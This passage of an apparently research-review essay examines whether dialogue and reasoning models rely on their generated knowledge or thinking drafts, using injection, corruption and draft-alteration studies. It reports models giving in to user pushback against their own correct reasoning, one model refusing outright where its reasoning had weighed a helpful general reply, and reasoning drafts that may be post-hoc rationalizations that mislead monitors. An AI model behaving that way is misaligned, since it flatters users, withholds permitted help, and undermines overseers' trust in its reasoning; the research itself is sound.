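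Quality can also stay the same when the reply depends completely on the knowledge. If a statement about tulips led TBS to suggest tulips every time, that suggestion would be as good as suggesting roses, so comparing quality would not reveal the dependence.

Zhou and colleagues could have measured use in the same experiment, since they already had a question for it. Annotators could have judged each reply against both the knowledge the model received and the knowledge it didn't. If they said that 77% of replies used the first and 30% used the second, the 47-point difference would be a rough measure of how much the knowledge adds, much as with Zhang's twin scenes. For the second piece, another statement that TBS generated for the same conversation would be fairer than random knowledge. Hardly any reply about flowers would seem to use a random statement about dogs, so the baseline would be too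 low.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that TBS gives better replies because its knowledge is decent. Their test supports this only in part, since it compares good knowledge with irrelevant knowledge and never with none. Irrelevant knowledge could make replies worse even if good knowledge doesn't make them better. TBS was also especially vulnerable to irrelevant statements, because hard matching gave it no examples of knowledge to ignore.

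### K2R's injected knowledge

Adolphs and colleagues replaced K2R's generated knowledge with their own text and printed the response model's replies.

When asked about the Dallas Cowboys' last playoff win, K2R generated the knowledge "2014". When Adolphs and colleagues changed this to "several years ago", the reply became "I think the last time they won a playoff game was several years ago." When they changed it to "good chance next week", which doesn't answer the question, K2R replied that it didn't know the last time the Cowboys had won, "but there is a good chance next week."

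In the conversation about the husky puppy, the injected sentence was about huskies delivering hot drinks in the Arctic for companies like Starbucks. K2R then replied that huskies work as delivery dogs for companies such as Starbucks. This reply is very hard to explain without the injected sentence, because a husky puppy would not normally bring Starbucks to mind.

The original husky reply is much weaker evidence. "Yes, they are used for sled racing" closely matches K2R's own knowledge, but the plain model, which had no knowledge step, replied, "Yes, they are used for sled dog racing." The conversation was evidently enough to produce this reply, so the knowledge may not have caused the match, even though the intervention in the same conversation shows that the knowledge can change the reply.

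The farmer's replies in the fantasy game show that knowledge can affect only part of a reply. K2R generated "the view" as its knowledge, and the replacements included "truck" and "Facebook". All three replies begin with "I'm doing well, thank you for asking", which is the plain model's entire reply, and the knowledge affects only what follows. When the knowledge is "not so great", the opening changes too, and the farmer says "Not so great, how about you?"

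Later in the game, the chameleon asks what the farmer loves about the top of the tree. K2R generates "the view" again as knowledge and replies "I love the view, it's so peaceful here". When Adolphs and colleagues replaced the knowledge with "instagram", the farmer still said he loved the view, and added that he wished he could capture it on his Instagram. The view had come up earlier in the conversation, so K2R could mention it without the knowledge, although a judge would surely have said that the original reply used "the view".

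K2R also seems to follow the wording of its knowledge more closely than the meaning. When the knowledge is "far away land", the farmer says that the birds sing to him "from far away land", which isn't quite grammatical. The model appears to have inserted the phrase without adapting it to the sentence.

Adolphs and colleagues chose all of these injections and which ones to print. The examples show that K2R's replies can follow altered knowledge, but we can't tell how often they do without knowing how many injections the researchers tried and how many failed.

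Their results on Google queries come closer to measuring how often replies use the knowledge, because they replaced the knowledge for every question in the test set. They gave the response model the correct answer instead of the question-answering system's output. The correct answer then appeared in 75.5% of replies, up from 39.0%. For the plain model, which received no knowledge, the figure was 4.2%.

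The replacement therefore changed at least 36.5% of the replies. The true share of replies that followed the change must be higher than this among the questions where the knowledge really did change. The question-answering system had already given the correct answer to 46.7% of the questions, which leaves 53.3% where it was wrong. If the whole improvement came from those, the reply switched to the correct answer in about

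36.5 / 53.3 ≈ 68%

of them. This is only one type of change, from a wrong short answer to a right one, in response to a direct question. Still, it is a rate from a whole test set, and it is much more informative than the printed examples.

Such strong dependence isn't always desirable, as the farmer's Facebook account suggests. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) treats the bias that supplied knowledge introduces as a causal effect. Its method subtracts this effect while the model generates the reply, so that redundant or mismatched knowledge influences the reply less.

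### Explanations with broken logic

The model that gave the Starbucks reply may have understood the injected sentence, or it may only have picked up its most striking words. Telling these apart requires alterations that keep the words but change how they fit together. Pei Zhou, who led the TBS study, had already worked on such a test, called CEDAR, with a different group. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) examines whether dialogue models understand the common sense that makes a reply reasonable.

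The researchers needed explanations for existing human replies. In pilot studies, they asked people to write them, but the quality varied too much. So they took 1,200 conversations from the four collections later used for TBS and had a language model generate five explanations for each final reply. The five covered an event, an emotion, a location, a possession and some other attribute that might have led to the reply.

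In one conversation, someone says they have found a buyer for a house. The other person replies that they are so happy and knew hiring a real estate agent was a good idea. One generated explanation is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy".

Three annotators checked each of the 6,000 explanations, and all three had to agree that it was relevant, plausible and more than a copy of an earlier turn. Only 1,560 (26%) passed. Plausibility was the hardest requirement, with a pass rate of 37%. Explanations based on location did worst, since a speaker's location often has nothing to do with what they say.

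CEDAR then corrupts the valid explanations in two ways. *Logical corruption* keeps the sentence readable but makes its logic wrong. It can swap the cause and the effect ("I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house"), negate the link ("does not cause"), or substitute an explanation that the annotators rejected, such as "I am in a house causes I am so happy". *Complete corruption* breaks the sentence itself by shuffling the words, reversing their order or dropping 30% of them.

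The test is whether the human reply is more probable after the valid explanation E than after the corrupted version E′:

P(R | E, H) > P(R | E′, H)

Accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds, so random guessing would give 0.5. The study also reports the difference in loss, which is how much the average negative log-probability per token rises when the corrupted explanation replaces the valid one. A difference of zero means the corruption had no effect on average.

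Zhou and colleagues ran the same test in their study of TBS. The table combines results from both studies and gives the range across the four collections of conversations.

| Model | Accuracy, broken logic | Difference in loss | Accuracy, ruined sentence | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.57 to 0.64 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| DialoGPT with further training on similar conversations | 0.39 to 0.50 | −0.54 to −0.05 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
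| TBS | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 1.14 to 1.47 |
| People | 0.9 to 1.0 | | 1.0 | |

TBS is strongly affected when the sentence is ruined. The loss differs by 1.14 to 1.47, so each token of the reply was typically three to four times as probable after the valid explanation as after the ruined one. With broken logic, each token was only about 5% to 16% more probable after the valid explanation, and accuracy was close to chance. A model's replies can evidently be very sensitive to the wording of the knowledge but barely sensitive to its logic.

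Plain DialoGPT did slightly better than TBS on broken logic, with an average accuracy of 0.61 compared with 0.58. But TBS also had further training on conversations from these collections, and DialoGPT fell below chance after similar training without knowledge, so the gap doesn't show that learning to write knowledge made the model worse at logic. TBS did better at both tasks than the version of DialoGPT with this further training.

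The accuracy figures are also imprecise, and neither study states how many pairs each is based on. If the 1,560 explanations are divided evenly among the four collections and each provides one pair, there are 390 pairs per collection and the standard error near chance is about 0.025. In that case, TBS is probably a little above chance overall, but the differences between 0.56 and 0.61 mean very little.

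### What a low score for logic means

Some of the corruptions in CEDAR shouldn't make much difference to the reply, even if a model understands them perfectly. The results therefore don't prove that these models fail to understand what they receive.

"I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house" reverses cause and effect, but a reader still learns from it that the speaker is happy and has found a buyer. Someone guessing the reply would find "I'm so happy" just as likely as before. People scored close to 1 because they can easily identify the valid explanation, which is a different task from judging how probable a reply is after each explanation.

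The explanations also contain part of the reply. "I am so happy" is the second half of the valid explanation, and it stays intact when the program swaps cause and effect or negates the link, but shuffling breaks it up. A model that copied phrases from its knowledge would therefore score near chance on swapped or negated explanations and much higher on shuffled ones, which is roughly how TBS scores. Copying seems a likely cause, since hard matching trained TBS to include a word from the knowledge in its reply.

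TBS's training also provided little information about the direction of a relation. The model's statements mostly have the form "X is related to Y", and "college is related to school" means the same as "school is related to college". Hard matching accepts a ConceptNet triple regardless of the order in which its two concepts appear in the conversation. A model trained this way is therefore unlikely to distinguish the buyer causing the happiness from the happiness causing the buyer.

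An edit such as "tulip is a type of flower" avoids these problems because it changes what the reply should be. Replacing a wrong answer with the right one, as in K2R, has the same advantage. CEDAR tests whether a model understands why a reply makes sense better than it tests whether the reply depends on the facts in the model's knowledge.

CEDAR's second test helps to rule out one explanation for the low scores. It adds the question "why" after the human reply and compares the probability of the valid explanation with that of the corrupted one:

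P(E | H, R) > P(E′ | H, R)

BlenderBot, a dialogue model from Facebook, preferred the valid explanation to the ruined one in 83% to 87% of these pairs, but its accuracy on ruined sentences in the first test was only 0.41 to 0.49. The model can distinguish scrambled text from natural text, but it assigns the human reply about the same probability after either.

All of these models have only a few hundred million parameters, so a current model would probably do much better on broken logic. The replies in CEDAR also come from people, so its scores have the same limitation as K2R's perplexity.

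### Unfamiliar knowledge

Interventions often give the model knowledge unlike anything it would write, so its behaviour afterwards may be weak evidence of how it normally works. TBS would never generate a scrambled sentence, and K2R would be very unlikely to come up with the Starbucks deliveries by itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if it would not, for instance because a person wrote the text or it came from another context. In its experiments on thinking drafts, off-policy edits tended to affect the model's decisions much less than on-policy ones. An off-policy edit can therefore make the reply seem less dependent on the knowledge than it is. It can also make the reply seem more dependent, if the edit merely confuses the model.

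Using the model's own text doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests a model that reasons about what it sees before deciding where to go. The researchers replaced its reasoning with a fixed text about a right-turn exit sign. They took this text from the model's own outputs to keep it similar to the training data, but used it for every navigation decision, including in scenes it didn't fit. TBS's random knowledge has the same weakness, since it is written in a familiar style but comes from another conversation.

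In the CEDAR study, Zhou and colleagues took the objection seriously, because most of their models had never received explanations as input. They trained one of them, BART-base, on half of the verified explanations and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on broken logic was still only around 60%. They also tested a model that had learned to reply from knowledge sentences in Topical-Chat, and it scored 0.49 to 0.50. (Oddly, the TBS paper prints exactly the same results for a different model, one that selects knowledge from ConceptNet, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

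These checks make it unlikely that the format alone explains the low scores for logic. They don't rule out the possibility that TBS's high scores on ruined sentences are partly due to unfamiliar input. All the knowledge in TBS's training data came from tidy templates, so scrambled sentences probably differ more from its training data than from DialoGPT's, which came from Reddit. Unfamiliar input could make any sensible reply less probable, regardless of what the sentence meant before it was scrambled.

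Training can also include wrong knowledge, so that a random replacement is not an unusual input during the test. This is true of the version of K2R with a confidence score, but testing that version would mostly measure how well the score works.

The best answer to the objection is to check whether the new reply contains specific content from the new knowledge that the old reply lacked. If it does, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because confusion could make a reply vague or incoherent but wouldn't make a model mention Starbucks. TBS's test couldn't use this argument because it measured only quality.

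Researchers could also control for wording by replacing "rose is a type of flower" with a paraphrase, such as "roses are flowers". If the paraphrase changes the reply as much as a statement about tulips does, the model is reacting to the wording, but if only the statement about tulips changes the reply, the model is reacting to the fact.

Researchers could also choose the alternatives from knowledge that TBS samples for the same history, much as Macar and colleagues do with reasoning.

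Where the samples are too similar, people can provide alternatives that at least suit the conversation. Zhou (2022), in *Reflect, Not Reflex*, presents a dataset of about 9,000 human replies, each of which follows one stated inference about a dialogue. With two inferences I₁ and I₂ for the same history, and a reply that follows each, R₁ and R₂, researchers could compare the matching pairs with the mismatched ones:

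D = log P(R₁ | H, I₁) + log P(R₂ | H, I₂) − log P(R₁ | H, I₂) − log P(R₂ | H, I₁)

Suppose that I₁ is about roses and I₂ about tulips. After the statement about roses, the model gives a suggestion of roses a probability of 0.4 and one of tulips 0.02. After the statement about tulips, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3. Then

D = log [(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.02)] = log 120 ≈ 4.8

Now suppose the statement about tulips is unfamiliar to the model, and this halves the probability of both replies. The 0.3 becomes 0.15 and the 0.05 becomes 0.025, but D is still 4.8 because the two halvings cancel. D is also unaffected if one reply is more common than the other. It would be misleading only if the unfamiliar statement changed the two probabilities by different factors for some reason unrelated to its content, which is a much smaller worry than the one we started with.

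## Whether the answer stage follows the reasoning before it

Current reasoning models work in the same two steps as TBS. They write a thinking draft and then, in the *answer stage*, write the text the user sees. The draft is much longer than "rose is a type of flower", and the model may try several approaches or backtrack in it.

Many models also explain their choice in the answer stage before they state it, which lets them reason afresh and change it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore divide the output into a draft T, an optional explanation G and a final answer y. If x is the question, the earlier formula for TBS becomes

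P(y | x, T) = Σ P(G | x, T) × P(y | x, T, G)

where the sum covers every explanation the model might write. The draft may settle the answer by itself, or the answer may hinge on what the model writes in G. Someone who monitors only the draft would miss a change that happens in G.

Most tests of the answer stage use multiple-choice questions, so a program can compare the letter at the end of the draft with the letter in the answer. This check doesn't work for dialogue, where different replies could follow from the same draft. The man who needs flowers, for example, might get a suggestion of roses or a question about his wife's taste. The multiple-choice results are therefore more clear-cut than those of the TBS study, but they don't come from dialogue.

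### Rewriting the end of a draft

Xiong and colleagues tested six open models. Four of them (R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, named for their billions of parameters) were trained on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other two, QwQ and OR1, have 32 billion parameters each and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test, and 88 questions on global facts from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They gave all six models the same drafts, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and repeated the experiment with each model's own drafts.

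They altered the conclusion of each draft in one of two ways. The *direct* alteration adds, without giving a reason, that "after considering all this" a particular wrong option is the most appropriate answer. For the *plausible* alteration, GPT-4o-mini matches the style of the draft and writes a short extra step that leads to the wrong option.

The model then answers twice from the altered draft, T′. In *standard answering*, it can explain before it answers. In *immediate answering*, it has to start with the answer, so G is empty. *Draft reliance* is the share of cases where the two answers are the same:

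M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅)

Here M stands for the model's final answer. *Draft-answer consistency* is the share of cases where the answer matches the altered conclusion:

M(x, T′) = conclusion of T′

One example is a question about a percentage of people from Tunisia as of 2018, with the options A (24%), B (39%), C (54%) and D (69%). The draft ends with B. In immediate answering, QwQ answers B and then adds that the other options are inconsistent with the data for Tunisia. In standard answering, it mentions a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, writes that 39% or higher is inconsistent with the data, and answers A.

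The answers differ, so this case fails the test of draft reliance. It passes the consistency test in immediate answering and fails it in standard answering. The draft was the same both times, and the models always chose the most probable token, so chance can't explain the difference. The explanation must have changed the answer. (It is a little worrying that QwQ cited the data for Tunisia in support of both answers.)

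### A stable answer may not be the draft's answer

The table gives the average percentages for the drafts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.7 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| R1-8B | 68.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 |
| R1-14B | 71.2 | 46.4 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| QwQ | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |
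| OR1 | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, reliance ranges from 48.7% to 83.8% and consistency from 19.5% to 46.4%. The consistency figures average standard and immediate answering. In standard answering alone, which is closer to normal use, consistency is only 19% to 39%.

QwQ has the highest reliance on GPQA and the lowest consistency. After the direct alteration, its two answers agreed in 87.4% of cases, but its immediate answer matched the altered conclusion in only 11.7%. So in at least

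87.4 − 11.7 = 75.7%

of cases, QwQ gave the same answer both times and it wasn't the one at the end of the draft. "Draft reliance" is a slightly misleading name, since a model that ignored the draft completely could score 100%. The measure shows only whether the explanation changes the answer.

QwQ's stable answers may have come from the question alone or from the rest of the draft, because the alteration leaves everything before the new ending in place. If a long draft argues for C and then ends with two sentences in favour of A, a model that answers C has departed from the draft's conclusion but may still depend heavily on the reasoning before it. Low consistency therefore doesn't show that the draft has no influence. The K2R interventions avoided this problem because they replaced the whole of a short text.

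After the direct alteration, R1-7B gave the altered conclusion at the end of the draft in 76.8% of its GPQA answers when it had to answer immediately, but in only 23.1% of its standard answers, where it could explain first. Immediate answering raised consistency on GPQA for every model after both alterations, except for QwQ after the direct one.

Arguments affected the larger models more. In standard answering on GPQA, R1-32B followed 17.4% of direct alterations and 42.8% of plausible ones, while R1-8B followed 41.5% and 27.2%, respectively.

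On MMLU, the answer stage relies heavily on the reasoning, probably in part because the answers are short. R1-14B wrote an average of 14 tokens in the answer stage on MMLU, compared with 214 on GPQA, and 14 tokens leave little room for an explanation that changes the answer.

OR1 is R1-32B with additional reinforcement learning, so comparing them suggests what that training does. Consistency fell from 40.8% in R1-32B to 29.9% in OR1 on GPQA, and from 81.8% to 49.6% on MMLU. Rewards for correct answers may teach a model to resist a wrong conclusion, though this is only one pair of models.

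All six models were more consistent on GPQA with their own drafts. R1-14B, for example, reached 59.2% instead of 46.4%. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that text a model wouldn't have written tends to affect it less. On MMLU, however, the results were mixed.

Xiong and colleagues note that a model can become more accurate by departing from its draft. A draft may contain the right answer but end with a wrong one, and the model may then return to the right one. The altered conclusions in their test are wrong by design, so a model that always followed its draft would get every question wrong. They accept this because they want to know whether people can monitor and control a model through its draft, which depends more on the answer following the draft than on the answer being correct.

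### Errors planted earlier in the draft

Xiong and colleagues also inserted misleading steps at the beginning, middle or end of a draft and let the model finish it. Some steps relettered the answer options, and others changed an option's content. A model passed if it corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion accordingly. On GPQA, the models passed in 45.5% to 58.1% of cases on average. In one failure on MMLU, the inserted list gave 19% as option C, but QwQ didn't comment on the new letters and still concluded with "B) 19%", as it had before the insertion.

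Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, asked ten open reasoning models questions about images and started each draft with a false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap. They counted only questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly. For everyday scenes, the models gave the answer implied by the false statement 46.0% of the time and the correct answer 49.8% of the time. Accuracy was 94% when the opening sentence was neutral, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself.

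By comparison, the four larger models in Xiong and colleagues' study followed only 15% to 24% of the direct alterations in standard answering on GPQA. The models and tasks differ, but an early error plausibly has more effect because the model can build the rest of its reasoning on it, while a late one conflicts with reasoning already there. A test that changes only the end of the draft could therefore understate how much the answer depends on the whole draft.

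The kind of input also matters. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, the models recovered 86% of the time on average. A dialogue history is also text, so dialogue models might correct errors in their drafts more easily than the image results suggest.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) use a stricter test that allows for justified changes of mind. They insert flawed reasoning at the start of the draft and let the model continue. They count the output as consistent if the draft, explanation and answer take the same position, or if a later part identifies what was wrong with an earlier one. QwQ's answer about Tunisia would have passed only if its explanation had identified a mistake in the reasoning for B.

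Han and colleagues call the model faithful on a question if it is consistent both with and without the inserted reasoning, and if the insertion changes the position taken in its later reasoning or answer. They tested twelve open models on 7,186 questions from seven tasks. 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. Failures were more common in maths and code than in law and paper review.

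The formula requires something to change, so a model fails if it finds the planted flaw, explains it and keeps its original answer. This is arguably the best thing the model could have done.

Closed models are difficult to test this way because their providers usually prevent users from editing the drafts. Han and colleagues tried putting the flawed reasoning in the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had written.

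### Agreement without a planted conclusion

A simpler check compares the draft's conclusion with the answer. It works on ordinary outputs, but it can't show whether the answer depends on the draft or merely agrees with it.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this check on five open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. All five came from the same 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Three language models judged whether drafts and answers matched, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues call a match "faithful" but say they don't mean it in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

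The researchers also started some drafts with misleading reasoning. Several models still answered correctly, but many of their correct answers differed from the draft's conclusion. The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions. When the researchers trained their own models, accuracy rose while consistency generally fell, much as with R1-32B and OR1.

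These models may not have needed their drafts much, which would make their answers less likely to follow the drafts. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by 5 to 6 points in the other two.

Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent. This comparison is only rough for the misleading drafts, because the researchers had to instruct the closed models to start with the misleading text instead of inserting it directly.

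Cao, Lu and colleagues (*CORA*, 2026) counted mismatches between draft and answer in four other vision-language models after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 8.1% on visual perception and 16.3% on puzzles. For the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, it reached 100% on puzzles, probably because a draft without a clear conclusion also counted as a mismatch. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the draft, which supports Xiong and colleagues' caveat.

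Adding a reward for consistency cut mismatches between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drafts and its answers on puzzles from 16.3% to 3.4%, while its accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. The model may have learned to base its answers on its drafts, or to write drafts that suit the answers it would have given anyway. Either change would lower the mismatch rate, so we can't tell from that rate which one happened.

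In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) compared draft reliance and consistency with their main score, which measures how well another model can detect from the reasoning whether a misleading hint in the question influenced the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and tested them at several points. The main score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose most in the first 300 of 800 training steps, by an average of 0.17 with training on following instructions and 0.06 with training on science.

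The researchers then altered the ends of drafts on five multiple-choice tests, from competition maths to medicine. For Qwen3-4B, the versions that scored well on hints also tended to score well with altered drafts. The smaller model showed the same relationship in maths, but less reliably on general questions.

They also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The hint scores tended to be higher when the draft and the answer attended more to the question, and lower when the answer attended more to the draft. They acknowledge that attention doesn't prove influence, but we would expect this pattern if the question were a common cause of the draft and the answer. They warn that the reasoning could then be "a faithful-looking rationalization" of the answer.

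### Pushback and open-ended replies

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested reasoning models in longer conversations. After a model answered a question, the user challenged it for eight turns with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions. A language model extracted the conclusion of each reasoning draft, and the researchers compared it with the visible answer. In one conversation about where tonsillar tissue is found, after the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's draft concluded that the answer was C, which is correct, but the model then answered D.

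Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its draft still had the right conclusion in 50.7% of cases on one set of questions and 50.0% on another. With thinking turned off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. The samples with thinking had only 67 and 40 cases, but the difference is too large to be chance.

It is less dramatic as a share of all questions, because thinking also made the model less likely to give in. On the first set, the rate of switching was 12.0% with thinking and 30.1% without it. Multiplying by the figures above gives roughly

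0.120 × 0.507 ≈ 6% with thinking, and 0.301 × 0.128 ≈ 4% without it

With thinking, the model therefore followed correct reasoning with a wrong answer only slightly more often. The main change was that there were fewer cases where it gave in both in its reasoning and in its answer.

In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most probable next token directly after the draft. An immediate answer would probably have been right, so the change seems to happen during the answer stage. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that immediate answers usually follow the draft more closely.

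Li and colleagues also removed the answer options from one set of questions, which made Qwen3-32B reply in its own words. The draft was still right in 55.1% of first switches, so the problem isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But each question had one correct answer, unlike most turns in a conversation.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) examined replies to questions with no single right answer. A judge model checks the reasoning and the reply for six kinds of mismatch, including *reversal*, where the reply contradicts the reasoning's conclusion, and *abandonment*, where the reply omits specific considerations that the reasoning raised. On open-ended moral questions, the judge found mismatches in 0.9% of outputs from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.0% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation, the rate was as high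 as 26%.

One mismatch involves a mission team that wants to drill faster, although this would probably kill any organisms near the site. The reasoning from gpt-oss-120b rules out a recommendation but raises the possibility of making a general statement about the ethics and pointing to planetary protection guidelines. The model's whole reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The low rates for open-ended replies are encouraging, but they are partly due to the task. Many different replies can follow from the same reasoning, so an open-ended reply is less likely to contradict it than a choice from four fixed options. The judge also detected only 71% of the mismatches in a set of test cases, and it had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Santano notes that even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could write it to justify a reply it would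 have given anyway.

### Adapting the measures to dialogue

Neither study altered the reasoning before an open-ended reply, as a dialogue version of Xiong and colleagues' test would have to. Such a test would also need a way to decide whether a reply follows a draft. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), on models that search for information, counts an answer as faithful if the latest block of reasoning entails the answer's claim. This is too strict for conversation. A draft that settles on roses doesn't entail "How lovely! Does she like red ones?", although the reply clearly follows the draft.

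It would be better to compare what the replies do, such as suggest roses, suggest tulips or ask about the wife's taste. To measure consistency, researchers could take a draft that settles on roses and rewrite all of it, not just the ending, to settle on tulips. They could then sample replies after each draft and have readers label them without seeing the drafts. Consistency would be the rise in the share of replies that suggest tulips, calculated in the same way as the effect of altered knowledge. Readers could label replies that give a reason for rejecting tulips separately, as *RFEval* would, but people rarely explain such things in conversation.

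Draft reliance is harder to adapt because a conversational reply usually isn't an explanation followed by an answer. The closest equivalent of immediate answering is to have the model state its intention in a few words right after the draft, such as "suggest roses", and then check whether a full reply written from the same draft carries out that intention.

Chance also matters more here, because dialogue models usually sample their replies. Suppose that after a certain draft the model chooses roses 70% of the time and tulips 30% of the time, both in its stated intentions and in its full replies. The probability that a stated intention matches a separately sampled reply is

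0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A score of 58% would then mean that writing the full reply made no difference. Researchers would need to know how often two full replies to the same draft agree before interpreting the score.

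## What evidence of use shows about a model's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues claim that the knowledge TBS generates explains the intent behind its replies, and even the model's inner workings. Their main evidence is that the replies use this knowledge. But a reply can use a statement that does little to explain why the model gave that reply, so the claim also needs an argument linking use to explanation.

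### From use to explanation

The TBS paper doesn't set out this argument step by step, but it contains all the parts:

1. The model writes the knowledge before the reply and receives it as input when it replies.
2. People judge that the replies use the knowledge about 77% of the time.
3. Replies get worse when irrelevant knowledge replaces the model's own.
4. So the knowledge is a faithful explanation of the reply.

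The premises are stronger together than separately. The model generates the knowledge before the reply, so it can't have made the knowledge up afterwards to justify the reply. The replacement test shows that the input to the reply step affects the reply, and the judgments link the content of the knowledge to the content of the reply. When TBS writes "school is related to college" and then wishes someone a good college experience, the simplest explanation is that it got "college" from its own statement.

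K2R's injected knowledge could further strengthen the argument for the claim, since very specific content, such as the Starbucks deliveries, turned up in the reply. The argument is quite good if its conclusion is only that the knowledge is part of the reason for many of the replies.

These premises are not enough to support the original conclusion, though, because a model's answer can be determined before the model writes the text that precedes it. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs "to rationalize a predetermined answer". Such steps can come before the answer in the text if the question has already determined what the answer will be. TBS's training encourages something similar, since its knowledge step learned to predict a word of the reply.

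There is also a gap between the judgments and the replacement test, because the judgments concern individual replies and the drop in quality is an average. Suppose that replacing the knowledge spoils 30 replies out of 100 and leaves the other 70 as good as before. If people had judged 77 of the original replies to use the knowledge, the number of those that the replacement spoils could be anything from

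77 + 30 − 100 = 7

to 30. The premises could therefore all be true although the replacement made no difference to the quality of 70 of the 77 replies.

A statement may affect the reply for a reason other than the one it expresses. "Rose is a type of flower" implies that roses are a sensible suggestion because they are flowers. But in the CEDAR test, breaking the logic of an explanation while keeping its words had little effect on TBS. The word "rose" may have influenced the reply much more than the relation between roses and flowers did.

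The statement about school can account for the word "college" in TBS's reply, but it doesn't support the claim about intent. The point of the reply is to express sympathy and good wishes, and the statement contains nothing about either.

### Three models with the same score

An example with invented numbers illustrates the common cause problem. Suppose each of 100 conversations has one obvious topic, as roses might be for the man who needs flowers.

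A hypothetical Model A writes a statement about the obvious topic and ignores it when replying, but still mentions that topic in 77 of 100 replies because the conversation suggests it. A hypothetical Model B is bad at finding topics by itself, but takes the topic from its knowledge in 77 of 100 replies. Annotators who see the conversation, the knowledge and the reply would score both models at 77%, even though only Model B uses its knowledge.

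Researchers could learn more by having each model reply without any knowledge, or by replacing each statement with one about a different suitable topic, such as tulips. The table includes a third model, C, which takes its topic from its knowledge, as B does, but would have found the obvious topic without it.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on the topic of the model's own knowledge | 77 | 77 | 77 |
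| Replies on that topic when the model has no knowledge | 77 | 20 | 77 |
| Replies on the new topic after a replacement | 0 | 77 | 77 |

Either test distinguishes A from B, but only the replacement test distinguishes A from C, because C's replies stay on the same topic when the knowledge is missing.

The comparison without knowledge therefore gives a minimum for how often a model takes its topic from the knowledge it wrote. At least 77 − 20 = 57 of Model B's replies would have been on another topic without the knowledge. For A and C the minimum is zero, which is correct for A but far too low for C.

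K2R's reply about the husky puppy looks like a case of Model C, since a plain model gave almost the same reply, but K2R's reply changed completely when Adolphs and colleagues changed the knowledge.

The generated knowledge belongs in an accurate account of how Model C arrived at its replies, because the topic did come from that text. But it would be of little help to someone who wants to stop the model from suggesting roses, because the model would still suggest them if the statement were deleted. People ask for explanations both to understand how a model reached a reply and to change what it does, and an explanation can be useful for only one of these purposes.

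TBS can't be a pure Model A, since random knowledge made its replies worse. It presumably resembles A in some conversations and B or C in others, but the published results don't show how often it resembles each.

### Two readings of the gap between 77% and 55%

In the TBS study, the comparison model received facts matched to the real human reply and used about 55% of them. The gap between that figure and TBS's 77% has at least two possible interpretations.

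One possible explanation for the gap is that a model's replies are more consistent with knowledge it would itself produce than with facts that suit somebody else's reply. If so, much of the gap reflects that consistency, and even Model A would show it.

The other reading, more favorable to both models, is that the comparison model may have been right to ignore useless facts like "long is related to full" and might have matched TBS with better ones. If so, the gap between them gives us no reason to distrust the 77%.

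Researchers could help decide between these two explanations by giving TBS's statements to the comparison model and having people judge whether its replies use them. If it used about 77% of them, the quality of the facts would explain the gap, whereas a rate near 55% would point to self-agreement. The result could still mislead, because both models started as DialoGPT-medium and may tend to produce text on similar topics. Using a reply model from a different family would make the test more reliable.

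The version of TBS with two separate models would also help, because shared parameters couldn't cause any agreement there. K2R's overlap scores already suggest that shared parameters aren't the main cause of agreement, so the conversation is a good candidate. Both readings may explain part of the gap.

### Influences that the text leaves out

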